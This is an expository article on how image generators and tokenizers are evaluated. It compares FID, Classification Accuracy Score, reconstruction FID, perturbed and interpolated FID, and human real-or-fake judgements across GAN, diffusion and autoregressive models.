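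Nash and colleagues found a much larger difference in precision, 0.36 for VQ-VAE-2 against 0.78 for BigGAN-deep. Recall was 0.57 for VQ-VAE-2 and 0.35 for BigGAN-deep. Rejection sampling probably explains the disagreement, because discarding badly classified images should raise precision. Their VQ-VAE-2 samples had an FID of 31.11, which matches the model's score without rejection sampling.

By this measure, nearly two thirds of VQ-VAE-2's unselected images do not closely resemble any real photograph, while BigGAN-deep's images miss nearly two thirds of the variety in real photographs. But Nash and colleagues computed precision on the same Inception features as FID, so the decoder's blur may have worsened VQ-VAE-2's precision too.

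### Training a classifier on generated images

Ravuri and Vinyals wanted a test that did not depend on distances between Inception features. Their Classification Accuracy Score (CAS) works as follows:

1. Replace every photograph in the ImageNet training set, about 1.28 million in all, with a generated image of the same class.
2. Train a ResNet-50 classifier from scratch on the generated images.
3. Test it on the real validation photographs, counting how often its first guess is right (top-1 accuracy) and how often the right class is among its five best guesses (top-5 accuracy).

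By Bayes' rule, a generator that has learned the right probability of each image given its class, p(image | class), also determines the right probability of each class given an image, which is what a classifier needs. If a classifier trained on the generated images does worse than one trained on photographs, the generator has not learned p(image | class) correctly.

Ravuri and Vinyals also trained classifiers on VQ-VAE-2's reconstructions and on BigGAN-deep's images at different truncation settings. A higher setting means less truncation and more variety.

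| Training images, 256 × 256 | FID | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 2.47 | 73.09% | 91.47% |
| VQ-VAE-2 reconstructions | 8.69 | 69.90% | 89.46% |
| VQ-VAE-2 samples | 38.05 | 54.83% | 77.59% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.5 | 14.37 | 15.66% | 32.88% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.0 | 7.42 | 39.07% | 62.97% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 11.78 | 42.65% | 65.92% |
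| BigGAN-deep, truncation 2.0 | 28.67 | 40.98% | 64.37% |

VQ-VAE-2 beat BigGAN-deep's best setting by about 12 points on both kinds of accuracy, despite its far worse FID. (The paper's abstract says that BigGAN-deep lost 27.9% of top-1 and 41.6% of top-5 accuracy relative to real data. The table shows the reverse, and a later survey, *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021), repeats the mistake.)

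The reconstructions again help separate the decoder's errors from the rest of VQ-VAE-2's. Training the classifier on reconstructions instead of photographs lowered top-1 accuracy by only 3.2 points, while training it on samples instead of reconstructions lowered it by another 15.1, so the decoder's blur hardly mattered for this purpose. Razavi and colleagues found that the blur still had some effect. When they passed the test photographs through VQ-VAE-2's encoder and decoder before classifying them, top-1 accuracy rose from 54.83% to 58.74% without retraining, because the training and test images now lacked the same fine detail.

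In the BigGAN-deep rows, raising truncation from 1.0 to 1.5 made the FID worse but the classifier more accurate. Across all the settings, the correlation between FID and top-1 accuracy was only 0.16. If FID predicted accuracy, the correlation would be strongly negative. FID and CAS therefore rank samples from even a single GAN differently, so a difference between their rankings does not by itself prove that FID is biased against likelihood-based models.

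CAS also shows which classes a model has failed to learn. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images recognised no real photographs of balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas. The one trained on VQ-VAE-2's images recognised some photographs from every class and was more accurate in 87.6% of classes.

Ravuri and Vinyals repeated the comparison at 128 × 128 pixels with a hierarchical autoregressive model (HAM). Like VQ-VAE-2, it generates codes first, but its decoder is also autoregressive and draws pixels one at a time, which avoids the blur of a single-pass decoder. HAM's FID was 46.05 and BigGAN-deep's was 4.22. Yet a classifier trained on HAM's images reached a top-5 accuracy of 77.33%, compared with 64.44% for one trained on BigGAN-deep's images and 88.79% for one trained on real photographs. A blurry decoder therefore can't be the only reason likelihood-based models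 did badly on FID and well on CAS.

### Did the pictures look better?

Ravuri and Vinyals conclude that FID and the Inception Score "unfairly penalize non-GAN models". CAS supports only part of that conclusion. It shows that images from VQ-VAE-2 and HAM were better replacements for a training set, a use that depends heavily on variety, but it doesn't show that they looked more realistic.

De Fauw, Dieleman and Simonyan (2019) had already compared HAM with BigGAN in *Hierarchical Autoregressive Image Models with Auxiliary Decoders*. They showed raters pairs of 128 × 128 images from 20 classes and asked which looked more realistic. The raters chose BigGAN's image in 77.01% of comparisons and HAM's in 22.89%. On a five-point scale for realism, HAM averaged 1.43, BigGAN 1.87 or 2.11 depending on truncation, and real photographs 2.94. BigGAN therefore ranked above HAM on both FID and human ratings,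 but below it on CAS. De Fauw and colleagues note that their test cannot measure diversity, which may well be where HAM was ahead.

Neither Razavi and colleagues nor Ravuri and Vinyals ran such a study for VQ-VAE-2. Razavi and colleagues compared its images side by side with BigGAN-deep's and judged them to be of "comparable fidelity". Their judgment is weak evidence, given the low precision that Nash and colleagues later measured for VQ-VAE-2.

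Ravuri and Vinyals acknowledge that CAS has theoretical gaps too. A generator that memorized the training set would score as well as real data. In principle, a mixture of noise and perfect images like the one Theis and colleagues described would too, because a classifier learns nothing about real photographs from noise.

Even the claim about usefulness depends on the task. When Ravuri and Vinyals added generated images to the real training set instead of replacing it, VQ-VAE-2's images did worse than BigGAN-deep's. Only BigGAN-deep images sampled with heavy truncation helped, and they raised top-5 accuracy by just 0.2 points. The advantage of likelihood-based models also disappeared on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Classifiers trained on images from two GANs reached accuracies of 71.87% and 76.35%, compared with 64.02% for images from PixelCNN, an autoregressive model.

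Both papers came from DeepMind and share an author, Oriol Vinyals, but BigGAN was also DeepMind work, so the company had no obvious reason to favour either system. The lack of independent replication matters more. *Cascaded Diffusion Models for High Fidelity Image Generation* (2021) and *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues, 2023) both reuse the original CAS figures for VQ-VAE-2 and BigGAN-deep instead of measuring them again. Still, an error large enough to reverse a 12-point lead seems unlikely, because accuracy moved by no more than 0.4 points when Ravuri and Vinyals changed the classifier's training setup.

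### What became of the score

CAS never replaced FID, partly because it needs class labels and over a million generated images. In 2019, training the classifier cost as little as $15, but generating the images could cost far more. De Fauw and colleagues took about 32 minutes to generate 25 HAM images on one graphics processor, using code they had not fully optimized. At that speed, generating a full training set would take about three years.

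Researchers did use CAS alongside FID, and diffusion models soon led on both scores. CDM, the model in *Cascaded Diffusion Models for High Fidelity Image Generation*, reached an FID of 4.88 and a CAS of 63.02% top-1 accuracy. Azizi and colleagues fine-tuned Imagen, a text-to-image diffusion model, on ImageNet, and it reached an FID of 1.76 and a CAS of 64.96%. Both scores rank Imagen first and CDM second, ahead of the 2019 systems. They differ only in whether BigGAN-deep or VQ-VAE-2 comes third.

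Azizi and colleagues also found FID and CAS "highly correlated" when they varied their model's sampling settings, which Ravuri and Vinyals had not found with BigGAN-deep. Adding 1.2 million of the model's images to the real training set raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.39% to 78.17%. The model was based on Imagen, which had already learned from a much larger collection of captioned pictures, and this may have contributed to the gain.

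Researchers still use this kind of test. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) applies CAS to generated medical scans. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues trained classifiers on images from thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025, using 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes. The newer models followed their prompts better and made more attractive pictures, but classifiers trained on their images performed worse when the prompt was only the name of a class. They attribute this mainly to a loss of variety and to unrealistic fine texture. The text-to-image models they describe are diffusion models, so more attractive images can be less useful for training even when the comparison includes no GAN.

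## Comparing image tokenizers by reconstruction FID

VQ-VAE-2's reconstructions of real photographs had an FID of about 10, and developers of later tokenizers routinely run the same test. They usually compare reconstructions of the ImageNet validation photographs with the originals and report the result as rFID. The test takes little compute because it needs no generator. But rFID depends heavily on the losses used to train the decoder, and it poorly predicts the quality of the images that the complete system will generate.

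### What rFID ignores

rFID compares two sets of images and takes no account of which reconstruction belongs to which original. Suppose a broken tokenizer returned the wrong validation photograph every time, but used each photograph exactly once. No reconstruction would match its original, yet the two sets would be identical and rFID would be a perfect 0.

Three other common measures compare each reconstruction with its own original:

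- **PSNR** (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error of the pixel values. The unit is the decibel, and higher is better.
- **SSIM** (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two images. Identical images score 1.
- **LPIPS** (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is the distance between the two images in the feature space of a pretrained classifier, adjusted to agree with people's judgements of distorted patches. Lower is better.

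PSNR and rFID can rank two decoders in opposite orders. Suppose the code doesn't specify the texture of a patch of grass. One decoder averages the possible textures into a smooth green, and another draws a random texture with exactly the statistics of real grass. The second decoder has twice the squared error of the first, so its PSNR is 3 decibels lower. But its rFID is 0 apart from sampling error, while the smooth grass raises the first decoder's rFID.

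Mentzer, Toderici and colleagues (2020), in *High-Fidelity Generative Image Compression*, cite a proof by Blau and Michaeli that the conflict is general. At a given file size, beyond a certain point, making the set of reconstructions more like real images makes each reconstruction less like its original.

Many tokenizers use LPIPS as their perceptual loss, and Mentzer and colleagues found that a model's LPIPS score improves when it is trained on LPIPS. A good score from such a tokenizer is therefore weak evidence of quality.

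### VQGAN against DALL-E's tokenizer

Esser and colleagues used rFID to show what VQGAN gained from its perceptual and adversarial losses. They compared it with the tokenizers from VQ-VAE-2 and DALL-E (OpenAI's 2021 text-to-image model), which were trained without either loss. The table gives the FID of reconstructed validation photographs, first against the originals and then against the ImageNet training set. Bits per image is the number of codes multiplied by the bits needed to specify one codebook entry.

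| Tokenizer | Codes per image | Codebook entries | Bits per image | FID, originals | FID, training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VAE-2 | 5,120 | 512 | 46,080 | not reported | about 10 |
| DALL-E | 1,024 | 8,192 | 13,312 | 32.01 | 33.88 |
| VQGAN | 256 | 1,024 | 2,560 | 7.94 | 10.54 |
| VQGAN | 256 | 16,384 | 3,584 | 4.98 | 7.41 |
| VQGAN | 1,024 | 8,192 | 13,312 | 1.49 | 3.24 |
| VQGAN | 5,120 | 512 | 46,080 | 1.45 | 2.78 |

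The VQGAN with 16,384 codebook entries had a reconstruction FID of 4.98, compared with 32.01 for DALL-E's tokenizer, while using about a quarter of the bits. A fairer comparison is the VQGAN with the same number of codes and the same codebook size as DALL-E's tokenizer, which scored 1.49. With VQ-VAE-2's layout, VQGAN scored 2.78 against the training set. Real validation photographs scored 1.62 in the same test, so VQGAN removed most of the increase in FID caused by VQ-VAE-2's decoder.

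None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the discriminator. VQGAN adds the perceptual loss and the adversarial loss at the same time, and its network also differs. OpenAI trained DALL-E's tokenizer on images from the web, while VQGAN was trained on ImageNet, the dataset used in the test. The two FID columns also use different reference sets. VQ-VAE-2's 10 is comparable to VQGAN's 7.41 rather than its 4.98, because the 10 and the 7.41 both use the training set as the reference.

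Esser and colleagues describe how, at 1,024 codes, DALL-E's tokenizer blurs textures such as stone and a squirrel's fur, while VQGAN keeps them crisp. At 256 codes, VQGAN's reconstructions still look realistic, but some parts, such as the squirrel's paw, no longer line up with the original. PSNR would penalize a displaced paw, but rFID hardly would if the paw still looks real.

DALL-E's developers dealt with the blur differently, by also reporting FID after applying the same blur to the real and generated images. This removes the fine detail that the tokenizer cannot reproduce. With a slight blur, DALL-E had a better FID than the GANs it was compared with. Blurred FID works for any generator, whereas FID*, the score that Razavi and colleagues computed against reconstructions, needs an encoder. But both scores hide a real fault when a model's images lack fine detail, because they measure only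 the quality of the rest of the picture.

### Changing only the discriminator

In *Scaling Image Tokenizers with Grouped Spherical Quantization*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2024) kept the tokenizer fixed and changed its adversarial training. They used ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, with 256 codes per image and a codebook of 8,192. They trained every version with LPIPS, so the differences below come from the discriminator and its settings. One type of discriminator scored image patches, as VQGAN's does, and another scored features from DINO, a network trained without labels.

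| Adversarial training | rFID | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.34 | 23.89 |
| Patch-based, original optimizer settings | 9.56 | 22.08 |
| Patch-based, tuned optimizer settings | 3.39 | 22.88 |
| DINO-based, original optimizer settings | 1.87 | 22.12 |
| DINO-based, tuned optimizer settings | 1.86 | 22.12 |
| The same, with VQGAN's adaptive loss weight | 2.69 | 23.40 |
| The same, with five times the fixed loss weight | 2.45 | 20.66 |

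The DINO-based discriminator cut rFID by almost two thirds but lowered PSNR by 1.8 decibels, or about 50% more squared error. With the adaptive weight, most of the rFID improvement remained and PSNR fell by only 0.5 decibels. Making the adversarial loss five times stronger worsened both scores, so a lower PSNR does not always come with a better rFID.

A discriminator can also make FID worse. The 9.56 was the best of six patch-based versions that differed only in their adversarial loss functions, and the worst scored 68.5. All six did worse than having no discriminator. Changing two optimizer settings lowered the 9.56 to 3.39, a bigger improvement than the discriminator itself brought over having none. A paper that runs an older patch-based tokenizer with poor settings can therefore make its own design look much better than it is. Wang and colleagues criticize comparisons with outdated versions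 of VQGAN for this reason.

rFID and PSNR conflicted similarly in tests without a discriminator. When the pixel loss and LPIPS had equal weights, rFID was 5.41 and PSNR was 23.85. Giving the pixel loss 50 times the weight of LPIPS raised PSNR to 25.68 but worsened rFID to 12.18. A tokenizer trained with a perceptual loss therefore has an advantage on rFID over one trained on squared error, even without a discriminator.

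Some of the DINO-based discriminator's advantage may come from leakage, though this is less of a concern than it was for Projected GANs, because DINO was trained without ImageNet labels.

### When people prefer the invented texture

A lower rFID could still reflect a real improvement. Mentzer and colleagues tested this with HiFiC, an image compression system that has the same basic parts as a tokenizer and trains its decoder against a discriminator. They also trained a version with the same network, squared error and LPIPS loss, but no discriminator.

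Fourteen people made 4,876 comparisons on 20 photographs. The original stayed on the right of the screen while they switched between two reconstructions on the left and chose the one that looked closer to the original. Their choices therefore measured faithfulness as well as realism. The researchers turned these choices into a ranking with the Elo system from chess.

With the original image in front of them, people clearly preferred HiFiC to the version without a discriminator, although the discriminator worsened PSNR and, slightly, LPIPS. They preferred plausible detail to missing detail. At 0.12 bits per pixel, HiFiC did about as well as a system trained only on squared error that used 3.4 times as many bits.

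The same study shows that FID exaggerates this preference. None of the measures Mentzer and colleagues tried predicted the whole human ranking, and they write that FID and the related Kernel Inception Distance "overly punish MSE-based methods". FID did correctly order the four models that shared a network, a squared error loss and an LPIPS loss, which were HiFiC at three file sizes and the version without a discriminator. Mentzer and colleagues therefore used FID to guide their design choices only while the network and those two losses stayed fixed.

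Tokenizer decoders have to invent more detail than HiFiC does. The VQGAN with 3,584 bits per image uses about 0.055 bits per pixel, less than half of HiFiC's smallest setting, so people's preference for HiFiC may not extend to tokenizers. Even with more bits, HiFiC redrew very small text so that it seemed to be in a different script, and it added noise to small faces. Mentzer and colleagues warn against using it for medical images or important documents. PSNR is the safer measure for these.

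### Diffusion decoders

A diffusion decoder can synthesize texture without a discriminator. For each code, it samples one plausible image instead of averaging over all of them. In principle, this gives it the same advantage in rFID as an adversarially trained decoder, and the same disadvantage in PSNR. The more useful distinction for rFID is therefore between decoders that average over possible details and decoders that sample one version of them.

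A tokenizer with a diffusion decoder may still be trained with an adversarial loss. CompTok, the tokenizer in *Composable Visual Tokenizers with Generator-Free Diagnostics of Learnability*, trains its diffusion decoder with the usual noise-prediction loss, but it also mixes codes from two photographs. No real image exists for the mixture to match, so an adversarial loss pushes the decoded result towards realistic images.

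The CompTok paper does not treat rFID as the measure to optimize. It argues that rFID tests the decoder only on codes the encoder produced from real images, while a generator has to produce its own codes.

### Better reconstruction, worse generation

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) found an example of this in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*. They used frozen pretrained networks as encoders and trained a decoder for each with a pixel loss, LPIPS and a discriminator. They also trained a second version of each decoder with random noise added to the features. They then trained a diffusion model of the same design on each network's features for 80 passes through ImageNet.

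| Encoder | rFID | gFID | rFID, decoder trained with noise | gFID, decoder trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.16 | 16.14 | 0.28 | 8.38 |
| DINOv2 | 0.49 | 4.81 | 0.57 | 4.28 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.53 | 6.69 | 0.82 | 4.93 |

MAE had by far the best rFID and the worst gFID. SD-VAE, the standard autoencoder from latent diffusion, had an rFID of 0.62, worse than all three, but a diffusion model of the same size trained on its codes reached a gFID of 7.13, less than half of MAE's.

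rFID also takes no account of how large the code is. Each of the three encoders turns a 256 × 256 image into 256 vectors of 768 numbers, or 196,608 numbers in all, exactly as many as the image has pixel values. SD-VAE's code has 4,096. An encoder that keeps 48 times as many numbers should reconstruct better, but the generator then has to learn to produce all of them.

The noise experiment gives cleaner evidence because only the decoder changes. For all three encoders, training the decoder with noise made rFID worse and gFID better. With DINOv2, Zheng and colleagues increased the noise in steps, and gFID improved each time, from 4.81 to 4.20, while rFID rose from 0.49 to 0.60. A diffusion model's output never matches the encoder's features exactly, and a decoder trained only on exact features handles the small errors badly. Training with noise makes the decoder more tolerant of these errors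 but loses some fine detail.

gFID can also change enormously while the tokenizer stays the same. With DINOv2 features, adjusting the noise schedule of the diffusion model to the size of the code lowered gFID from 23.08 to 4.81. In this case the improvement was real, but it need not be. Esser and colleagues trained a large transformer on the codes of FFHQ faces and kept two checkpoints, the one that predicted new faces best and a much later one that had memorized the training faces. The FID was 9.6 for the first and 2.68 for the second. Negative log-likelihood on held-out faces exposed the memorization, and FID rewarded it.

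### Why the two scores diverge

One explanation is that some codes are easier for a generator to learn than others. Esser and colleagues varied how strongly VQGAN compresses the image, while the transformer always processed 256 codes at a time. With little compression, reconstructions were excellent, but 256 codes covered only a small part of the picture. At an intermediate setting, the transformer produced faces with half a beard. Stronger compression allowed 256 codes to cover the whole face and made the codes easier to predict, until the reconstructions broke down. The best setting for generation therefore compressed the image more than the best setting for reconstruction.

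Another explanation is sampling errors. In *Image Tokenizer Needs Post-Training*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that a tokenizer's decoder trains on correct codes, but an autoregressive generator sometimes picks wrong ones. If a single wrong code visibly distorts the picture, a tokenizer with an excellent rFID can produce poor images. To address this, after training the generator they trained only the decoder further, on codes in which the generator had replaced some of the correct ones, and gFID fell from 1.60 to 1.36. This extra training also used a discriminator, so better tolerance of wrong codes may not explain the whole gain.

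*Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) offers a third explanation, which applies to diffusion models. Training for reconstruction pushes the codes of different images apart, because this makes them easiest for the decoder to distinguish. But a diffusion model makes new images partly by blending training examples, so its samples can land in the empty space between codes, where the decoder has not been trained to produce images. Codes that overlap more are harder to reconstruct from, but the points between them are more likely to give a realistic image.

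### Perturbed FID

Qiu and colleagues proposed perturbed FID (pFID) to measure how well a decoder works when some codes are wrong. They encode real images, replace 50% to 90% of the codes with random picks from the nearest few hundred codebook entries, decode the result and compute FID against the originals. They average the FID over 15 combinations of how many codes they replace and how far away the replacements may be. They chose these ranges so that the altered codes resemble those a real generator produces.

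To test it, they trained the same autoregressive generator, LlamaGen, on the codes of eleven tokenizers. These are the results for the smaller of two model sizes, without guidance:

| Tokenizer | Codebook entries | rFID | pFID | gFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen | 16,384 | 2.19 | 13.12 | 26.34 |
| IBQ | 16,384 | 1.41 | 16.35 | 30.19 |
| VQGAN-LC | 16,384 | 3.27 | 16.78 | 31.35 |
| VQGAN | 16,384 | 4.50 | 18.18 | 37.39 |
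| XQGAN | 8,192 | 0.81 | 7.91 | 25.43 |
| TiTok | 8,192 | 1.03 | 3.55 | 25.66 |
| IBQ | 8,192 | 1.87 | 19.62 | 30.91 |
| RobusTok | 4,096 | 1.02 | 2.28 | 9.47 |
| XQGAN | 4,096 | 0.91 | 6.98 | 13.58 |
| MaskGIT | 1,024 | 2.28 | 4.20 | 18.02 |
| IBQ | 1,024 | 2.24 | 6.37 | 35.33 |

Qiu and colleagues report no clear correlation between rFID and gFID, but a strong one between pFID and gFID among tokenizers with the same codebook size. Their table supports the second claim reasonably well. It contains eleven pairs of tokenizers with equal codebook sizes, and pFID ranks ten of them in the same order as gFID, while rFID does so for eight. With the larger generator, the counts are nine for pFID and five for rFID.

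Across all eleven tokenizers, however, the Spearman rank correlation with gFID (1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse) is 0.71 for rFID and 0.68 for pFID. With the larger generator, the correlations are 0.40 and 0.55. So rFID is somewhat informative about gFID here, and pFID is not reliably better when codebook sizes differ.

The researchers trained RobusTok, their own tokenizer, on the kind of damage that pFID measures, so its low pFID is unsurprising. Training for pFID can also make other scores worse. In one of their experiments, damaging the codes of half the training images at a constant strength improved pFID from 6.98 to 4.52 but worsened rFID from 0.91 to 3.97 and gFID from 7.91 to 9.31.

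### Interpolated FID

Xu and colleagues test the space between codes directly with interpolated FID (iFID). They encode each validation photograph, find a training photograph with a similar code, take the point halfway between the two codes and decode it. iFID is the FID between these decoded images and the original photographs, so it is low if the halfway points decode to realistic pictures. A mathematical argument supports the choice of the midpoint. Near the end of sampling, when little noise remains, a diffusion model's samples should gather around the lines joining neighbouring training codes.

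They trained diffusion models in two sizes on the codes of up to 13 published autoencoders and correlated several scores with gFID. For the larger model without guidance, the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two scores follow a straight line, was 0.89 for iFID and −0.06 for rFID. Across both sizes, with and without guidance, it ranged from 0.82 to 0.89 for iFID and from −0.15 to −0.04 for rFID. The correlation with gFID rose from −0.06 when they decoded the original code to 0.37 a tenth of the way to the neighbour, 0.63 a fifth of the way and 0.89 at the midpoint.

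PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS predicted generation quality less well than rFID, and better reconstruction by these measures tended to go with worse generation. The correlation between PSNR and gFID was 0.79. Since a high PSNR is good and a high gFID is bad, PSNR ranked the autoencoders in nearly the reverse order of their generation quality. Five of the 13 autoencoders trained only for reconstruction, and most of the others also learned to match pretrained features or to cope with damaged codes. Those extra objectives could have both improved generation and lowered PSNR, so the correlation does not mean that blurring the reconstructions would improve a generator.

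Thirteen autoencoders is also a small sample. The usual 95% confidence interval for iFID's correlation of 0.89 runs from about 0.67 to 0.97, so iFID is still well ahead. The interval for rFID runs from about −0.59 to 0.51, so these data do not rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. Xu and colleagues compared several versions of iFID on the same autoencoders and adopted the one with the strongest correlation. A simpler version, with straight-line interpolation and fewer training photographs, reached 0.78. They also trained every diffusion model for only 40 passes through the data, which may favour codes that are quick to learn over codes that would do better with longer training.

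The CompTok paper proposes two related scores, neither of which uses Inception features. The first, mode connectivity, decodes points along the line between the codes of two similar images. A separate model gives each decoded image a loss, which is lower for more realistic images, and the score is the lower of the two end-point losses divided by the highest loss along the line. A value near 1 means the images stay realistic along the whole line. The second score starts from a random code, adjusts it by gradient descent until the decoder reproduces a given photograph, and measures how fast the error falls. A slow fall suggests that the decoder ignores part of the code.

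iFID does use them, and so does the gFID it predicts. If a tokenizer's discriminator or perceptual loss happens to suit Inception features, both scores will improve together and the correlation between them will remain high. iFID can therefore save a developer the cost of training a generator on an unpromising tokenizer, but it cannot show whether a low gFID comes from better pictures.

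## Checking the ranking against human judgement

Researchers need human judgements to find out whether a lower FID means better pictures. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) collected them on the largest scale so far in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, the most direct test of whether FID treats families of generators unequally. They compared 41 generators: 13 trained on CIFAR-10, 11 on ImageNet, 9 on the FFHQ faces and 8 on LSUN-Bedroom. With one deliberate exception, they ran each generator at the settings that gave its best FID.

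### Real or fake

Each participant saw images from one generator, mixed with an equal number of real photographs from its training set. They judged whether each image was real or fake, one at a time, starting with 40 practice images and then 200 that counted. Participants knew that half the images were real, had no time limit and learned the right answer after every response. At least 25 people judged each generator's images, and in all 1,036 people gave about 207,000 answers.

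Each generator's score is its human error rate, the share of the 200 images that people misclassified. A rate of 50% means they could only guess, so higher is better for the generator. Salimans and colleagues had found that feedback makes people better at this task. In pilot tests, however, Stein and colleagues saw no significant difference between the first and second halves of the 200 images, which suggests that most of the learning happened during practice.

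They then ran an analysis of variance for each dataset. This method tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than the variation inside the groups would explain. Here each group consisted of the participants who had judged one type of model. The type of model made a significant difference on all four datasets (p < 0.001), and follow-up comparisons between pairs of types gave these rankings:

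| Dataset | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | GAN | VAE | Flow |
| ImageNet | Diffusion | Transformer and GAN, level | | |
| LSUN-Bedroom | Diffusion | Transformer, GAN and consistency model, level | | |
| FFHQ | GAN, diffusion and transformer, level | VAE | | |

The transformers generate a tokenizer's codes. The consistency model is related to diffusion models and can generate an image in one step.

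The analysis shows that other participants would probably rank these models the same way, but not that other models of the same types would, because some groups are very small or very mixed. The VAE and flow groups on CIFAR-10 contain one model each. The CIFAR-10 GAN group includes old models such as WGAN-GP, with an error rate of 17.0%, alongside StyleGAN-XL, which at 39.9% is level with one of the diffusion models. FFHQ had only one diffusion model, and Stein and colleagues could not reproduce its published FID of 4.98, getting 8.11 instead.

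### Where FID and people disagree

The ImageNet results, in order of FID, show how little the two measures have in common:

| Model | Type | FID | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | Diffusion | 2.80 | 28.6% |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 15.3% |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 4.16 | 21.2% |
| LDM | Diffusion | 4.29 | 30.9% |
| ADM, guided and upsampled | Diffusion | 4.75 | 26.9% |
| ADM, guided | Diffusion | 5.58 | 24.8% |
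| MaskGIT | Transformer | 5.63 | 18.3% |
| BigGAN | GAN | 7.94 | 15.8% |
| RQ-Transformer | Transformer | 9.71 | 22.3% |
| ADM | Diffusion | 11.84 | 26.6% |
| DiT-XL/2, strong guidance | Diffusion | 17.24 | 33.0% |

All six diffusion models have a higher human error rate than any of the three GANs. But five of the six have a worse FID than both GigaGAN and StyleGAN-XL, and two have a worse FID than BigGAN.

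On LSUN-Bedroom, a GAN has the best FID, 1.79, but people trying to tell its images from real ones were wrong only 14.8% of the time. For the diffusion model ADM, which has a worse FID of 2.20, they were wrong 38.7% of the time.

Leakage probably explains part of this. Two of the three bedroom GANs are Projected GANs, and StyleGAN-XL also has a discriminator built on a pretrained network. That design had already given FastGAN a good FID for faces that people liked less than StyleGAN2's. But the disagreement remains when neither model was trained with a pretrained discriminator. BigGAN has a better FID than unguided ADM, yet people misclassified 15.8% of images in its test and 26.6% in ADM's. Among the bedroom models, the original StyleGAN has a better FID than the diffusion model iDDPM (2.65 against 4.54), but people misclassified fewer images in its test (21.7% against 29.7%).

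### Diversity, rare images and copying

FID also measures diversity, which a real-or-fake test ignores, so the diffusion models might have deserved their worse FID for a lack of variety. To check this, Stein and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set contains. It starts from a table of similarities between all pairs of n images, divided by n. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of this table, then

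Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

A hundred identical images score 1, and a hundred images with nothing in common score 100.

The researchers calculated the diversity score separately for each ImageNet class and averaged the results, because the score for a whole set can be misleading. Strong guidance makes DiT's images of the same class look much alike. With Inception features, strong guidance raised the score for the whole set from 89 to 130, but lowered the average score per class from 5.5 to 3.3. With DINOv2 features, the average per class was 15.9 for training photographs, 14.2 for ordinary DiT and 5.6 for DiT with strong guidance.

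By this measure, GigaGAN's variety was much further from that of real photographs than most diffusion models' was, and yet it had a better FID than most of them. Lack of variety therefore cannot explain the diffusion models' worse scores in general. The comparison of BigGAN with ADM points the same way. On DINOv2 features, ADM has a recall of 0.85 and BigGAN 0.39, so ADM seems to be ahead on both realism and coverage. (Stein and colleagues caution that recall does not measure diversity alone.)

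A second possibility was that people mistake unusual images for fakes, which would penalize generators that produce unusual images. Stein and colleagues tested this on the real photographs, where "fake" is always the wrong answer. They compared the share of people who called each photograph fake with a score for how rare it was. They found no relationship on ImageNet and FFHQ, and weak ones on CIFAR-10 and LSUN-Bedroom (correlations of 0.06 to 0.28), which they attribute to poor pictures and computer-rendered scenes among the supposedly real photographs.

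On LSUN-Bedroom, removing the 6% of photographs that people most often called fake eliminated the relationship. This test is not very convincing, because removing the most extreme answers would weaken almost any correlation. On CIFAR-10 with Inception features, a correlation of 0.22 remained after the same step. But FID and people agree best on CIFAR-10, so that correlation can hardly explain their disagreement on ImageNet.

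The third possibility was copying, since a model that reproduces training photographs would do well with human judges. For each generated image, Stein and colleagues measured the pixel distance to the nearest training image and divided it by that training image's average distance to its own nearest neighbours. A very small ratio indicates a copy. Most of the CIFAR-10 models had copied some images exactly. On the other three datasets they found no conclusive evidence of exact copying, and fewer than 0.5% of DiT's ImageNet pictures closely resembled a particular training photograph. They could not rule out that models combined pieces of several photographs.

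### Changing the features but not the formula

FID could fail because of its features or because of its formula. Stein and colleagues separated the two by keeping the Fréchet distance and replacing Inception-v3 with eight other networks. They recommend DINOv2, which learned without labels from 142 million images. Their score, FD-DINOv2, applies the same formula to DINOv2's 1,024 features, again with 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images. Its values are much larger than FID's. Real ImageNet validation photographs score 21, DiT 79 and BigGAN 401.

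*Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) lists the Pearson correlation between each of the two scores and the human error rates. A score that matched human judgement perfectly would have a correlation of −1, because a lower distance should go with a higher error rate.

| Dataset | Models | FID | FD-DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | −0.96 | −0.98 |
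| ImageNet | 11 | 0.37 | −0.76 |
| LSUN-Bedroom | 8 | −0.15 | −0.93 |
| FFHQ | 9 | −0.61 | −0.50 |

On ImageNet, FID's correlation with human judgement has the wrong sign, but only because the comparison includes DiT with strong guidance, an exception Stein and colleagues made to study lost variety. Without that model, the correlation is about zero. FD-DINOv2 does much better on ImageNet and on bedroom images. On faces it does slightly worse than FID, but with nine models neither correlation is statistically significant.

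Changing the formula while keeping the features made little difference. Kernel distance, which does not fit Gaussians, ranked the models almost exactly as the ordinary Fréchet distance did, and so did Chong and Forsyth's extrapolation to unlimited images. *GICDM* (2026) tested other fidelity measures, which use distances between neighbouring images, against the same human data. Almost none of them correlated significantly with the human data when they used Inception features.

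This is good evidence that Inception features cause most of the disagreement, but the Fréchet formula can still mislead. Vashist and colleagues object that FD-DINOv2 still compares only two fitted Gaussians and combines fidelity and coverage in one number.

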